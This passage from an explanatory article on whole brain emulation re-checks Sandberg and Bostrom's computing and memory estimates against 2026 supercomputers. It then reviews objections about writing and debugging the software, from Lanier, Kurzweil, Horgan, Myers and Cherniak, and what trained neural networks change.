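| Level | Operations for each item | Steps per second | FLOPS | Year for $1 million, supercomputer trend | Year for $1 million, commodity trend |
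|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 per connection | 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | 10^3 per millisecond per compartment | 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | 10^3 per substance in each compartment | 10^4 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The tables leave out the body and its environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a body with realistic muscles would need about 10^14 FLOPS, and an environment convincing to all the senses several times that. Together these would add only about a thousandth to the level 4 figure.

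The storage figures are somewhat low. The eight bytes for each connection include four for the address of the other neuron, but four bytes can distinguish only 4.3 billion neurons, far fewer than a human brain has. Level 5 leaves no space for addresses and allows one byte per variable, which is too coarse for a voltage. Using four bytes for each variable would quadruple the memory and delay the projected date by about three years, since memory per dollar was expected to grow tenfold every 4.8 years.

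### Where the dates came from

The two columns of processing dates use different trends. For ordinary computers, instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. Floating-point speed had grown a little more slowly, so Sandberg and Bostrom used a tenfold gain every 6.4 years. The fastest supercomputers had improved tenfold every 3.7 years, partly because each generation had more processors. In year t, a million dollars would buy

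commodity trend: 2.33 × 10^12 × 10^((t − 2007)/6.4) FLOPS

supercomputer trend: 1.026 × 10^15 × 10^((t − 2008)/3.7) FLOPS

At level 4, the supercomputer has to become about a thousand times faster for the same price. That takes three tenfold gains, or 11 years, which gives a date of 2019. The commodity computer needs 5.6 tenfold gains, or nearly 36 years, which gives 2042. Every further factor of ten in the requirement adds 3.7 years to the supercomputer date and 6.4 to the commodity date, so the gap between them widens from 23 years at level 4 to 43 at level 6.

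A larger budget brings the dates forward. For a project with a billion dollars, Sandberg and Bostrom subtracted 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates and 19.1 from the commodity dates. They subtracted almost the same amounts for emulating a mouse brain, which has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain.

Kurzweil was more optimistic about the trend. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that computing power per dollar doubled about every year, which gives a tenfold gain every 3.3 years. He also called enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence.

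### Checking the arithmetic

Several of the printed figures do not match the numbers beside them. At level 4, for example, 10^15 connections, each needing 10 operations a thousand times a second, require 10^19 FLOPS, but the printed figure is 10^18. Correcting this moves the dates 3.7 or 6.4 years later.

The level 5 error, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. A thousand operations per millisecond is a million per second, so 10^15 compartments need 10^21 operations per second. The printed 10^22 results from counting a thousand operations for each of the 10,000 steps in a second, instead of for each millisecond. Using the correct figure moves the dates 3.7 or 6.4 years earlier.

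The level 6 row multiplies correctly, but it has 10^16 compartments where level 5 has 10^15, with no explanation. Somebody may have mistakenly copied the number of variables from level 5. If so, the level 6 figure is also ten times too high.

A larger error affects every date in the supercomputer column. The column starts from 1.026 × 10^15 FLOPS, the speed of Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which cost about $100 million. Sandberg and Bostrom give that price elsewhere in the report, but the printed dates are right only if Roadrunner cost $1 million. A million-dollar machine would have started a hundred times slower, so the dates should be 7.4 years later.

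| Level | FLOPS as printed | FLOPS recalculated | Dates as printed | Dates recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^18 | 10^19 | 2019 or 2042 | 2030 or 2049 |
| 5 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 2033 or 2068 | 2037 or 2061 |
| 6 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 2044 or 2087 | 2052 or 2087 |

An appendix contains another estimate for level 5, and both of its results are wrong. It multiplies 10^15 compartments by 1,200 operations each and gives the total as 1.2 × 10^18 FLOPS. But 1,200 is Izhikevich's figure for simulating one millisecond of a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, so the total per second is 1.2 × 10^21. A forecast of when emulation would arrive based on the printed figure would be 11 or 19 years too early. The same row gives the memory as 1.12 × 10^28 bits, but 14 bytes for each compartment makes 1.12 × 10^17 bits, or 14,000 terabytes. The printed number is too large by a factor of 10^11, probably because someone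 multiplied by the number of neurons twice. Zanichelli and colleagues repeated the incorrect memory figure in 2025 as the top of the range of storage estimates.

Most of these slips are no larger than the uncertainty in the inputs. With 10^14 synapses, the low end of the usual range, the level 4 product falls back to 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom called their entries "quite debatable" and pointed out that a factor of ten changes the date by only about five years. They mainly concluded that human emulation "should be possible before mid-century" if level 5 is detailed enough. With a million-dollar budget, that holds on the supercomputer trend but not on the commodity trend. With a billion dollars, the recalculated dates are 2026 and 2042, respectively.

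One assumption matters much more than the slips. The level 4 figure charges for updating every connection every millisecond, although most synapses are idle most of the time. The report's own formula for the cost of a simulation charges for a synapse only when a spike arrives. With 10 operations per update and one spike per neuron per second, the formula gives

10 × 10^11 × 10^3 + 10 × 10^15 × 1 ≈ 10^16 FLOPS

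The lower estimate is about 10^16, a thousandth of 10^19 and close to the figures Kurzweil and Merkle reached. This reduction is possible if a synapse changes between spikes in a way simple enough for the program to calculate the whole change when the next spike arrives, but not if the synapse depends on chemistry that is always changing.

### What the early simulations imply

The simulations of 2006 and 2007 provide a check that does not depend on counting operations by hand. Djurfeldt's model of cortex used 1,045 FLOPS per synapse and ran 5,942 times slower than a living brain. For a human brain in real time, the same program would need

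1,045 × 5,942 × 10^15 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOPS

This estimate falls between the printed and recalculated figures for level 5. The agreement is partly luck, because Djurfeldt's neurons had six compartments each and the table assumes ten thousand. The figure of 1,045 also includes time that the processors spent waiting. Scaling by neurons instead of synapses gives only 3 × 10^20, but synapses accounted for most of the computation in that model, and it had unusually few of them.

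IBM's mouse-scale run provides a similar check on level 4. Its 4,096 processors had a peak speed of about 11 trillion FLOPS, judging by Blue Brain's machine, which had twice as many. They simulated 50 billion synapses at a tenth of real time. Scaled up to 10^15 synapses in real time, that comes to about 2 × 10^18 FLOPS, for a network that was firing very little.

### What the money buys in 2026

El Capitan, an American supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, runs at 1.809 exaflops (1.809 × 10^18 FLOPS) on the standard Linpack test (Ma 2026, *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*). Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million. At that price, a million dollars buys about 3 × 10^15 FLOPS, roughly 1/300 of the printed requirement for level 4 and 1/3,000 of the recalculated one.

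Roadrunner delivered about 10 million FLOPS per dollar in 2008, and El Capitan delivers about 3 billion, a 300-fold gain in 16 years, or tenfold every 6.5 years. The cautious commodity trend therefore held almost exactly, even for supercomputers. If it continues, a million dollars will buy the 10^19 FLOPS estimated for level 4 in the late 2040s.

Chips made for artificial intelligence cost less for a given speed because they use less precise arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues give a theoretical speed of 100 exaflops in 16-bit numbers for a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 10^15 operations per second per chip. If a chip costs $30,000, a million dollars buys about 3 × 10^16 operations per second. A small laboratory could then easily afford Moravec's 10^14, roughly as he predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he expected cheap machines to have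 the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 would cost about $600,000, whereas he had expected a brain's worth of computing to cost $1,000 by around 2020.

The largest public supercomputers have also fallen behind the forecast. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 TOP500 ranking at 2.198 exaflops (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). That is about 2,100 times Roadrunner's speed, but a tenfold gain every 3.7 years would have produced a machine more than forty times faster than LineShine. Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that power, cooling and space might soon slow this trend. LineShine exceeds the level 4 requirement as printed but reaches about a fifth of the recalculated one. It would have to be about 450 times faster to meet the level 5 requirement.

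### Memory and communication

Linpack scores overstate how well these machines would simulate a brain, because Linpack's calculations reuse the same data many times. Processors spend much more of their time fetching data on a second test, HPCG. By Xinhua's figures, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops on HPCG, which is 1 per cent of its Linpack speed.

Brain models behave much more like the second test. *CerebroSim*, the simulator built for LineShine, ran 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of the machine's nodes. Feng and colleagues measured 24.44 petaflops of useful arithmetic, about 1.1 per cent of those nodes' theoretical maximum. When a spike arrives, the program has to look up thousands of synapses and update cells scattered across memory, but it does very little arithmetic for each. Messages between processors averaged 357 bytes, while the network approaches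 full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes.

Their model also avoided most of the storage problem because its synapses never changed, so the program could regenerate them when needed, as Izhikevich's had done in 2005. An emulation would have to store its connections. In a test on a small part of the brain, regenerating synapses and using a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent of the original.

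LineShine has enough memory to hold those connections, with about 13 petabytes across its 22,680 nodes, more than the 8 petabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for level 4. But only about 1.5 petabytes of this is fast memory. Even if all 8 petabytes fitted there, the processors would need about 44 milliseconds to read them once, and a level 4 model that updates every synapse has to read them every millisecond. The model would therefore run at least 44 times slower than a brain, although the arithmetic alone would slow it only about fivefold.

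The gap between processing speed and bandwidth has been growing for decades. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a tenfold gain takes about 4 years for processing, 10 for memory and 14 for communication. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed the beginning of this problem when they found that access times improved much more slowly than capacity. They suggested that emulations might need many small processors, each with its own memory, but their projected dates for emulation depend only on arithmetic and storage.

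The storage forecast was also much too optimistic. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of memory, or about 9 terabytes per million dollars of the machine's price, whereas the figure in the tables for 2019 was 8,000. The comparison is hard on the forecast, because the price includes the processors and the machine uses an expensive kind of memory. But cheaper memory is slower, and slow memory is already a problem for LineShine.

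### Recent estimates

Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that emulating a human brain in real time would take about 10^19 FLOPS and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The processing figure happens to match the recalculated one for level 4, but it covers more detailed neurons. They considered a simple model with integrate-and-fire neurons and a more complex one in which each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use.

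Most of the reduction from level 5 comes from using five compartments per neuron instead of the ten thousand Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. At 1,200 operations per millisecond per compartment, the compartments of 10^11 neurons need only 6 × 10^17 FLOPS. Synapses then account for most of the computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the total by a few more orders of magnitude, though by less in a dense network that fires often.

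For a mouse, they estimate 5 to 10 petaflops and 1 to 2 terabytes. At El Capitan's price, that much processing costs about $2–3 million. The original level 4 dates for a mouse were 2008 and 2023, so the commodity trend was again close.

A human model of this kind would need a tenth of the 100,000-chip cluster's theoretical speed to run in real time. If it used only 1 per cent of that speed, as the simulation on LineShine did, it would run about ten times slower than a brain. Neither of the two models includes long-term learning, neuromodulators or glia, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that such an emulation could not form new memories. They also accept that a faithful copy might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

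Simpler estimates have hardly changed since 1989. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites a range of 10^15 to 10^17 operations per second and adopts 10^16 as a rough unit for comparing computers with brains, without assuming that a computer of that speed could reproduce a mind.

All these figures are for running a finished model. Its makers would first have to fit the unmeasured settings to recordings, which can mean running the model many times. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the computing power needed for fitting varied too much to estimate, so a laboratory with a computer fast enough to run the emulation might not have one fast enough to build it.

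## The objection that the software could not be written

A computer fast enough to run a brain would still need a program. Many critics of the mid-2000s were willing to grant most of the hardware forecasts, but asked who would write the software. Supporters replied that they could learn what to write by studying the brain. The two sides were often arguing about different things, because "software" could mean any of three things.

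"The software" could mean a program that implements the principles of intelligence. To write one, people would have to work out how a brain recognises a face, learns a word or makes a plan, and turn the answer into instructions. Reverse engineers and most AI researchers wanted to write such a program.

"Software" could also mean an emulator, which consists of the update rules for neurons and synapses plus the settings that make the model one particular brain. Or it could mean interpretation software, which extracts those settings from brain images. Somebody copying a brain needs both but, if the copying argument is sound, does not need the principles.

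| Software | What its makers have to know | Where most of the information lies |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of intelligence | What the brain computes, and how | In the instructions |
| Emulator | How each type of part responds to its inputs | In the settings, about 8,000 terabytes at level 4 |
| Interpretation software | How a cell's appearance relates to its wiring and behaviour | In examples that people have already checked |

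An objection can be fatal to one of these and miss the others.

### Faster computers, brittle programs

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, attacked the idea that faster hardware would bring machine intelligence. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) accepted that computing speed per dollar was doubling every eighteen months, and that a machine a million times faster than his own might be cheap in thirty years. But he called it the "Great Shame" of computer science that programmers did not write much better software as their machines improved. He admitted that this was slightly unfair, since speech recognition and translation had got better.

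Lanier blamed the trouble mainly on what he called brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends." A large program also accumulates old code that newer code has to work with, and every mismatch between the two takes up somebody's time. Scaling was another problem. Ten years earlier, a program on Lanier's laptop had taken an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster and had a far larger disk, and the same job took all night.

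If a program compares every item with every other, a hundred times as many items means ten thousand times as much work, so a computer a hundred times faster still takes a hundred times as long as the old one took with the smaller set. Different parts of a machine also improve at different rates, and the slowest part limits the speed of the whole. The capacity of Lanier's disk, for example, had grown faster than the speed of the connection to it.

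He disputed the prediction that computers would soon design their own successors. People would have to write the program that began this process, and he saw "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He did not expect software to evolve by itself either, because more than a decade of work on Darwinian programming had produced some impressive isolated results but had not improved software in general. He also thought that whatever changes quickly can't change very much, as with germs, which adapt quickly to a new drug but would need a very long time to become owls.

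All of this concerns the principles of intelligence, and much of it does not apply to an emulator. The computation an emulator needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of synapses, if firing rates stay the same. Its program is mostly one short calculation repeated an enormous number of times, so little old code can accumulate. Lanier's point about uneven improvement does apply and has held up, because memory and communication have improved far less than processing speed and now limit brain simulations more than arithmetic does.

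Lanier's passage about biology is more relevant to emulation. He saw biologists building useful databases and models that could not exchange data, a "fractured mess of data and modeling fiefdoms", with tired researchers carrying information between them. Setting an emulator's parameters would require measurements of wiring, channels, receptors and genes from many laboratories. Blue Brain's modellers faced this problem when they had to adapt data from one species, age and brain region to another.

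Lanier left open whether software is unwieldy because programmers make mistakes or because large software has to be. He claimed only metaphorical support for the second possibility. That November, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) pressed the doubt about forecasting further. He asked whether exponential trends predict anything, or whether people get them by connecting milestones they have picked for the purpose.

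### Kurzweil's game plan

Kurzweil replied on Edge in July 2001 that software was improving exponentially too, only more slowly. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every year. He said his own teams of three or four people now did in a few months what a dozen or more had needed a year or more to do 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, that is roughly a fourteenfold gain. Doubling every six years would give an eighteenfold gain over the same period, so his figures are at least consistent.

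Kurzweil's figures also support much of Lanier's objection. Over thirty years, his rates multiply computing power by a billion but programmers' output by only 32. His reply works only if the program for intelligence is small enough for teams 32 times as productive to write, and productivity figures cannot show whether it is.

Kurzweil's best example was speech recognition. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that needed three hours of training and could not recognise continuous speech. By 2001, $50 bought one with a 100,000-word vocabulary that needed five minutes of training. The neurologist Steven Novella used the same example against him in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), writing that gains in accuracy had been shrinking and that people had taken up speech recognition much more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. Novella suggested, with figures he called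 symbolic, that each further improvement of 1 per cent might be ten times as hard as the last. At Kurzweil's rate, computers become ten times as powerful for the money every 3.3 years. On Novella's figures, that exponential growth would produce only a steady improvement of 1 per cent every 3.3 years.

Kurzweil put more weight on another answer, that programmers could take the design of an intelligent machine from the brain instead of inventing it. He pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. Used as the first stage of a speech recogniser, these models could pick out one speaker against background sound, which earlier systems could not do. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect similar models of all the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, by about 2031.

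Kurzweil repeated this answer for years. *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reprints a summary of his position, which describes the "game plan" as learning the brain's principles of operation and then programming them. In a letter to *Commentary*, he said that the principles of human intelligence would be known within a quarter century, and again called the estimate conservative. According to Science 2.0, the complaint that "software is stuck in the mud" was still among the criticisms he set out to answer in a later talk.

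This is a plan for reverse engineering, and Watts's work is fair evidence that it can succeed with some regions. But hearing and early vision are favourable cases, because an experimenter can control the sound or image and knows exactly what the brain received. In *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (2008), Novella described a model of the human visual system, built by Tomaso Poggio at MIT, that recognised objects better than earlier programs. He was impressed, and gave Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 a high probability. But he trusted the hardware half of the forecast more, since a conceptual obstacle could delay the software for an unknown length of time. By 2010 he still expected success eventually but would not guess when.

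The AI journals also took up Kurzweil's argument, which rested on finding the brain's principles and programming them. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, reviewed it in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build a general AI himself, responded to both men in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Criticism of Kurzweil's argument, however good, does not affect Hanson's scenario, because Hanson had assumed from the start that nobody would find the principles in time.

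### The neural code

The science journalist John Horgan doubted that neuroscientists were anywhere near discovering what he called the neural code. An article posted by BrainHQ (2004) defines this code as the rules that turn electrical and chemical pulses into perceptions, memories, emotions and decisions, and compares it to the brain's software. In *The Consciousness Conundrum*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Horgan (2008) granted that neuroscience was thriving. The Society for Neuroscience had grown from 500 members in 1970 to almost 40,000, and researchers could record from single neurons and were building implants for deafness, blindness and paralysis. But he argued that they still did not understand how a brain produces a mind. In a later version of the article, *The Singularity and the Neural Code* in *Scientific American*, he wrote that uploading "won't be possible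 unless we crack the neural code".

This is a serious objection to Kurzweil's position, because anyone who wants to program the principles has to find them first, and a large and busy field had not. But when applied to copying, the objection conflates the question of what a pattern of spikes means with the question of which features of the pattern affect the next cell.

A clerk can copy a letter in a language she can't read, as long as she can tell the writing from the stains. Similarly, an emulator's makers don't need to know what the brain's spikes mean, but they do need to know whether the exact timing of a spike matters and which chemicals change its effect, because those facts go into the update rules. Neuroscientists had not settled these questions in 2008 either, so a weaker form of Horgan's objection still applies to emulation. But Shiu and colleagues' model of a fly's brain carried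 a taste signal from the tongue to a muscle without anyone decoding the spikes.

Horgan's article also cites the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who stressed that every brain is unique and changes constantly with experience. Messerly (2016) took up this theme in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, writing that extracting a psyche from a brain would be exceedingly difficult if each psyche is irreducible.

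If your brain stores the word "pterodactyl" differently from mine, a dictionary compiled from my brain can't be used to read yours. Because each brain is unique, emulation would scan a particular one. The copy would include both the stored word and the cells that use it, in that brain's own format, so differences between brains would be much less of a problem than they are for mind reading.

The brain's constant change is a real difficulty, because a scan records a single moment. The copy needs the right rules for learning if it is to go on changing as the person would have. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation with fixed synapses would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories.

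### What a small genome proves

Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design was small enough to program. He reasoned that because the genome produces the brain, the brain's basic design can't contain more information than the genome does. The human genome takes up about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetitive. In 2001 he estimated on Edge that 23 million bytes would remain after compression, less than Microsoft Word takes up. By 2010 his estimate was 50 million.

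At fifty characters a line, 50 million bytes is about a million lines of code. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak cited estimates of up to 10 million lines for the control software of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence plan of the 1980s. If Kurzweil was right, the design of the brain is about a tenth the size of a program that the Pentagon had seriously considered commissioning.

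In August 2010 the biologist P. Z. Myers attacked this reasoning on his blog, after reading a press report of a talk Kurzweil had given. Part of the quarrel was about what Kurzweil had said. The press reported that he expected the brain to be reverse-engineered by 2020, but his date was 2030. Kurzweil also denied claiming that anyone could work out the brain from the genome alone. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes him as saying that the work draws on studies of single neurons, scans of connections and much else. Both men therefore agreed that researchers have to study the brain itself, but they disagreed about whether the size of the genome limits how complicated the brain can be.

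Myers argued that a gene specifies a protein, but what the protein does depends on the other proteins it interacts with, and the gene's sequence does not list those interactions. Novella agreed more with Myers than with Kurzweil, though he thought Myers too harsh. Kurzweil had limited his claim to the brain "prior to the brain's interaction with its environment", and Novella also objected that no such brain exists. The visual cortex needs light to organise itself, depth vision needs two working eyes, and the language areas need exposure to language.

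One can put the dispute as an inequality about description lengths:

adult brain ≤ genome + cell machinery and chemistry + a lifetime's input + chance events during growth

Someone who knew every term on the right side of the equation could, in principle, calculate the brain on the left. Kurzweil was correct that the genome is a small term, but his conclusion depends on the other terms being small too.

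The input is larger than the genome. The lowest estimate of human memory that Sandberg and Bostrom collected is Landauer's, at 1.5 × 10^9 bits over a lifetime. That is about 190 million bytes, nearly four times Kurzweil's figure for the genome, and most of the other estimates are more than a million times higher than Landauer's.

Chance contributes even more. Kurzweil himself wrote that the genome sets up processes which begin randomly and then organise themselves, and that the data on the brain's connections are a million times larger than the genome. The 8,000 terabytes that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed for a level 4 model is 160 million times his 50 million bytes. Some of that would compress, but nobody can recover the rest from DNA, which never contained it. Identical twins, for example, have different memories although their genomes are nearly the same.

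The chemistry is a different kind of obstacle, because the laws that govern molecules are short but working out their consequences takes an enormous amount of computing. Most of the estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom cited put the number of human proteins at around 100,000 after cells have modified them, and one study estimated 650,000 interactions between pairs of proteins. Their table gives 10^43 FLOPS for modelling a brain molecule by molecule in real time, and simulating a brain's growth from an egg would mean sustaining that rate for years of simulated time.

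Kurzweil also argued from repetition in the brain. He said the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. Novella agreed that the modules repeat but pointed out that each copy connects to different places. The connections in the primary visual cortex form a fairly simple map of the visual field, but nobody knew of any such map in regions that deal with abstract thought.

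Cherniak had drawn much the same line in 1988. He thought a compact genetic code could easily lay out the path from the retina to the visual cortex, but found it much harder to imagine one for a set of concepts that includes "telephone". He also estimated how many items an adult's mind holds. Someone who learns one new thing every waking minute and forgets nine-tenths of them has over two million memories by the age of seventy. Adding words, facts, goals, faces and skills brought his total to about three million. On that basis he judged the mind's program to be at least a hundred times the size of the missile-defence software, which is at least a thousand times Kurzweil's million lines. The two estimates need not conflict, because Kurzweil was counting what people inherit and Cherniak was counting mostly what they learn.

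The genome limits how many kinds of basic parts a modeller can encounter. Sandberg and Bostrom mention at least 143 genes for one large family of ion channels, although cells combine the genes' products into at least ten times as many variants. Because these parts repeat, a programmer can write one rule and use it a billion times. Neither fact shortens the list of connections, which someone would still have to read out of a brain.

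### A short program and a very long list

In Sandberg and Bostrom's account, the database of a brain's parts can be very large and messy, provided that a machine fills it in. People would write only the rules, and those can be short. For example, the simplest model of a spiking neuron needs only five operations per millisecond.

In one sense the program already existed, since researchers had been running detailed neurons on simulators called GENESIS and NEURON for years. These had grown very complex because their designers wanted users to be able to add new features easily. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulator might not need that flexibility once the basic neuroscience was settled. This partly answers Lanier, since old code accumulates mainly when requirements keep changing. But during development the requirements would change with every newly discovered channel or transmitter, and it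 is hard to say when basic neuroscience counts as settled.

The core calculation also needs a careful numerical method, because a neuron's voltage changes very quickly during a spike and slowly at other times. A careless method gives wrong answers or breaks down altogether. The core would also need a good deal of ordinary software around it, including a simulated body and surroundings, and a supervising program to allocate processors, make backups and keep intruders out. Sandberg and Bostrom expected no great trouble from the body, because an existing model with 200 bones and more than 300 degrees of freedom already ran on a normal workstation. The surrounding programs would have ordinary bugs, which their developers could fix in the usual way.

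The problem with this reply is that nobody can write a rule, however short, before knowing it. Kurzweil had claimed on Edge in 2001 that computers could already emulate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of neurons, accurately and in great detail. But the rules were far from complete, as models of learning show. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides fire together. A programmer can write that rule in one line and store only the synapse's current strength. Other models in use by 2008 tracked more than thirty chemicals inside a single synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that a handful of variables would be enough, but they had no firm estimate of the number needed.

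Unlike most of Horgan's objection, Myers's point about proteins applies to detailed copying, and it is stronger here than against the genome argument. Many proteins behave differently depending on which small chemical groups are attached to them. A protein with ten places for such a group can be in 2^10, or 1,024, different states, and what it does in each may depend on its neighbours. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged that the number of types could become enormous for this reason. If a copy had to include those differences, it would be doubtful that scientists can understand the parts well enough, as the argument for copying assumes.

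Interpretation software presents a more practical worry. Programs can now trace neurons, but inferring a neuron's behaviour from its image remains largely unsolved. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that computer games and business paid for faster processors and research budgets paid for better microscopes, but hardly anyone outside emulation needed software to estimate the parameters of every cell in a brain. They therefore found progress in this software the hardest to forecast. They also doubted that money would speed it up, because an understanding of how neurons work is harder to buy than more microscopes.

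### Debugging a copied mind

Suppose the software is finished and the copied brain has a seizure. The cause could be a wrong update rule, a missing chemical, a bad estimate of synaptic strength, two neurons that the tracing program merged, or a time step that was too long. A programmer who knew what each region was supposed to do could look for the fault, but the attraction of copying a brain was that nobody would need that knowledge.

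Cherniak had argued that people could never verify a program for a whole mind. Studies of ordinary software found about one error in every hundred statements, even after proper testing, and corrections tended to contain more errors than the original code. In the 1980s, programmers had proved the correctness only of programs well under 500 lines long. They can now prove far larger programs correct, but a proof needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has one for a mind.

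No one can check every case either. Checking whether 138 independent beliefs are consistent with one another means examining 2^138 combinations. Cherniak imagined a computer that examines one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, and it would not have finished by now even if it had started at the Big Bang.

Cherniak contrasted programs with computer memory, which is far more reliable although it has more parts. The parts of a memory are mostly independent, so a manufacturer can test a sample and trust the rest. In a program, every part can affect many others, so an error spreads. An emulator resembles memory in that most of it is a stored list, but the list describes a network, and once the program runs, the entries affect one another as much as any lines of code. Cherniak saw little difference between debugging instructions and debugging data.

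If one connection in a thousand were wrong, a human emulation would contain a trillion errors. Random errors might do little harm, because brains cope with synapses that often fail and with cells that die. An error that affected every synapse of one type would be much worse, and nobody could find it by reading through the list of connections.

Sandberg and Bostrom accepted much of this. "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", they wrote. They meant broad knowledge of how the brain's small parts behave, which is far less than a theory of the mind. This weakens the slogan that copying needs no understanding. The remaining claim, that copying needs less understanding than programming intelligence does, is plausible but harder to measure.

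They also complained that neuroscience was still at an early "debugging" stage, in which people check their data when something looks odd. They wanted testing built into every step, and several of their proposals isolate one possible source of error.

They suggested testing interpretation software on manufactured data. Koene had written NETMORPH, a program that grows artificial neurons with realistic shapes and connections. A laboratory could cut the result into virtual slices, give them to the interpretation software and compare its output with the network NETMORPH had made. The test is cheap and exact, but the slices contain only the difficulties the programmer thought to include.

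For the update rules, they suggested starting with a reference model as detailed as possible and simplifying it until its behaviour changed. Someone would still have to check the reference model against living tissue.

To test the whole process of fixing, slicing, imaging, interpretation and simulation, they suggested training an animal before scanning it. If a snail or an insect had learned to respond to a signal and its emulation responded too, the memory must have survived every step. An emulated mouse could be given harder tests, and larger mammals would follow before anyone tried a human. They also proposed testing a simulated body by connecting it to a real animal and seeing whether the animal was fooled.

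Emulating a trained animal is the best of these tests, because the experimenters know in advance what the animal learned, and a generic model of the species would not reproduce it. But a mouse cannot show whether a human copy would keep higher abilities such as grammar. The scan also destroys the original, so the makers of a human copy could compare it only with records and the memories of people who knew the person.

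Cherniak asked whether anyone could rationally rely on an unverified mind program as much as on a human taxi driver. But nobody has verified the taxi driver either. Passengers trust him because he has passed a test and driven for years without killing anyone, and because they know roughly how people go wrong. An emulated driver could take the same test and build up its own record. It might not go wrong in the ways people do, though, because an error in an update rule could produce a failure that no human brain has ever had.

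### What trained networks change

Cherniak quoted Alan Turing, who in 1950 wanted to allow for a machine that works even though its builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because they arrived at it largely by experiment. The language models of the 2020s fit this description well. Training sets the billions of numbers inside such a model, and no programmer wrote the rules it uses to translate a paragraph or fix a computer program.

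This undermines an assumption that Lanier and Horgan shared with Kurzweil, that people would have to find the principles of intelligence before a machine could be intelligent. Such principles may well exist, and trained networks may follow some of them, but people did not need to write them down.

Lanier described colleagues who hoped that better hardware would let a neural network grow large and fast enough to have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system, but he did not believe it would happen. His doubt was reasonable given the evidence in 2000, but he underestimated what training could do. He was more accurate about the brittleness of hand-written software. A language model can handle a misspelt question that would have stopped an older program, which suggests that brittleness comes from how those programs were made and is not inherent to software. Trained networks also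 fail in odd ways, and their makers often can't locate the fault in the network.

Kurzweil came closer to what happened when he said, in his reply to Lanier, that neural networks and other self-organising methods could produce complicated behaviour without the brittleness of explicit logic. Researchers later trained large networks on recordings, which got speech recognition, his favourite example, past the plateau that Novella had described. But Kurzweil expected the design to come from detailed models of the brain's regions, and language models were not designed that way.

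Large neural networks help clarify what the genome argument can and can't show. The code that trains such a network is short, but the trained network is enormous, and its contents depend on the text it learned from and the random numbers it started with. Someone who has only the training code can make another capable network, given enough text and computing power, but can't recover a particular one that was trained before. Kurzweil was right that a compact set of instructions can lead to great ability, but Novella was right that the instructions don't describe the finished product, which a copy of a person has to reproduce.

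Trained networks change less for emulation itself, because a training procedure can end with any settings that give the right output, while an emulator has to use the settings its subject's brain had. Trained networks also do not supply the missing rules for how synapses and neuromodulators behave.

Language models provide examples for both sides of the dispute about understanding. Their makers can read every number in a model and know exactly how each one enters the calculation, yet they do not know how the model does most of what it does. This illustrates Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that complete knowledge of the parts need not bring insight into the whole. It also gives their critics an example, because people with such complete access to a system still find it hard to locate and repair a fault.

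Interpretation software has improved the most. Researchers have trained neural networks to trace neurons, and the same method might work for estimating a synapse's strength or a cell's firing pattern from its image, if they had enough training data from cells that had been both imaged and recorded.

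## Whether emulation or directly programmed AI would come first

If copying a brain takes less understanding than designing a mind, the first machine as intelligent as a person might be a brain emulation. The alternative was directly programmed AI, which people design or train without copying a brain. People guessed throughout the mid-2000s at which would come first. The order mattered because much of the commercial case for emulation depended on directly programmed AI arriving late.

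### The case for emulation

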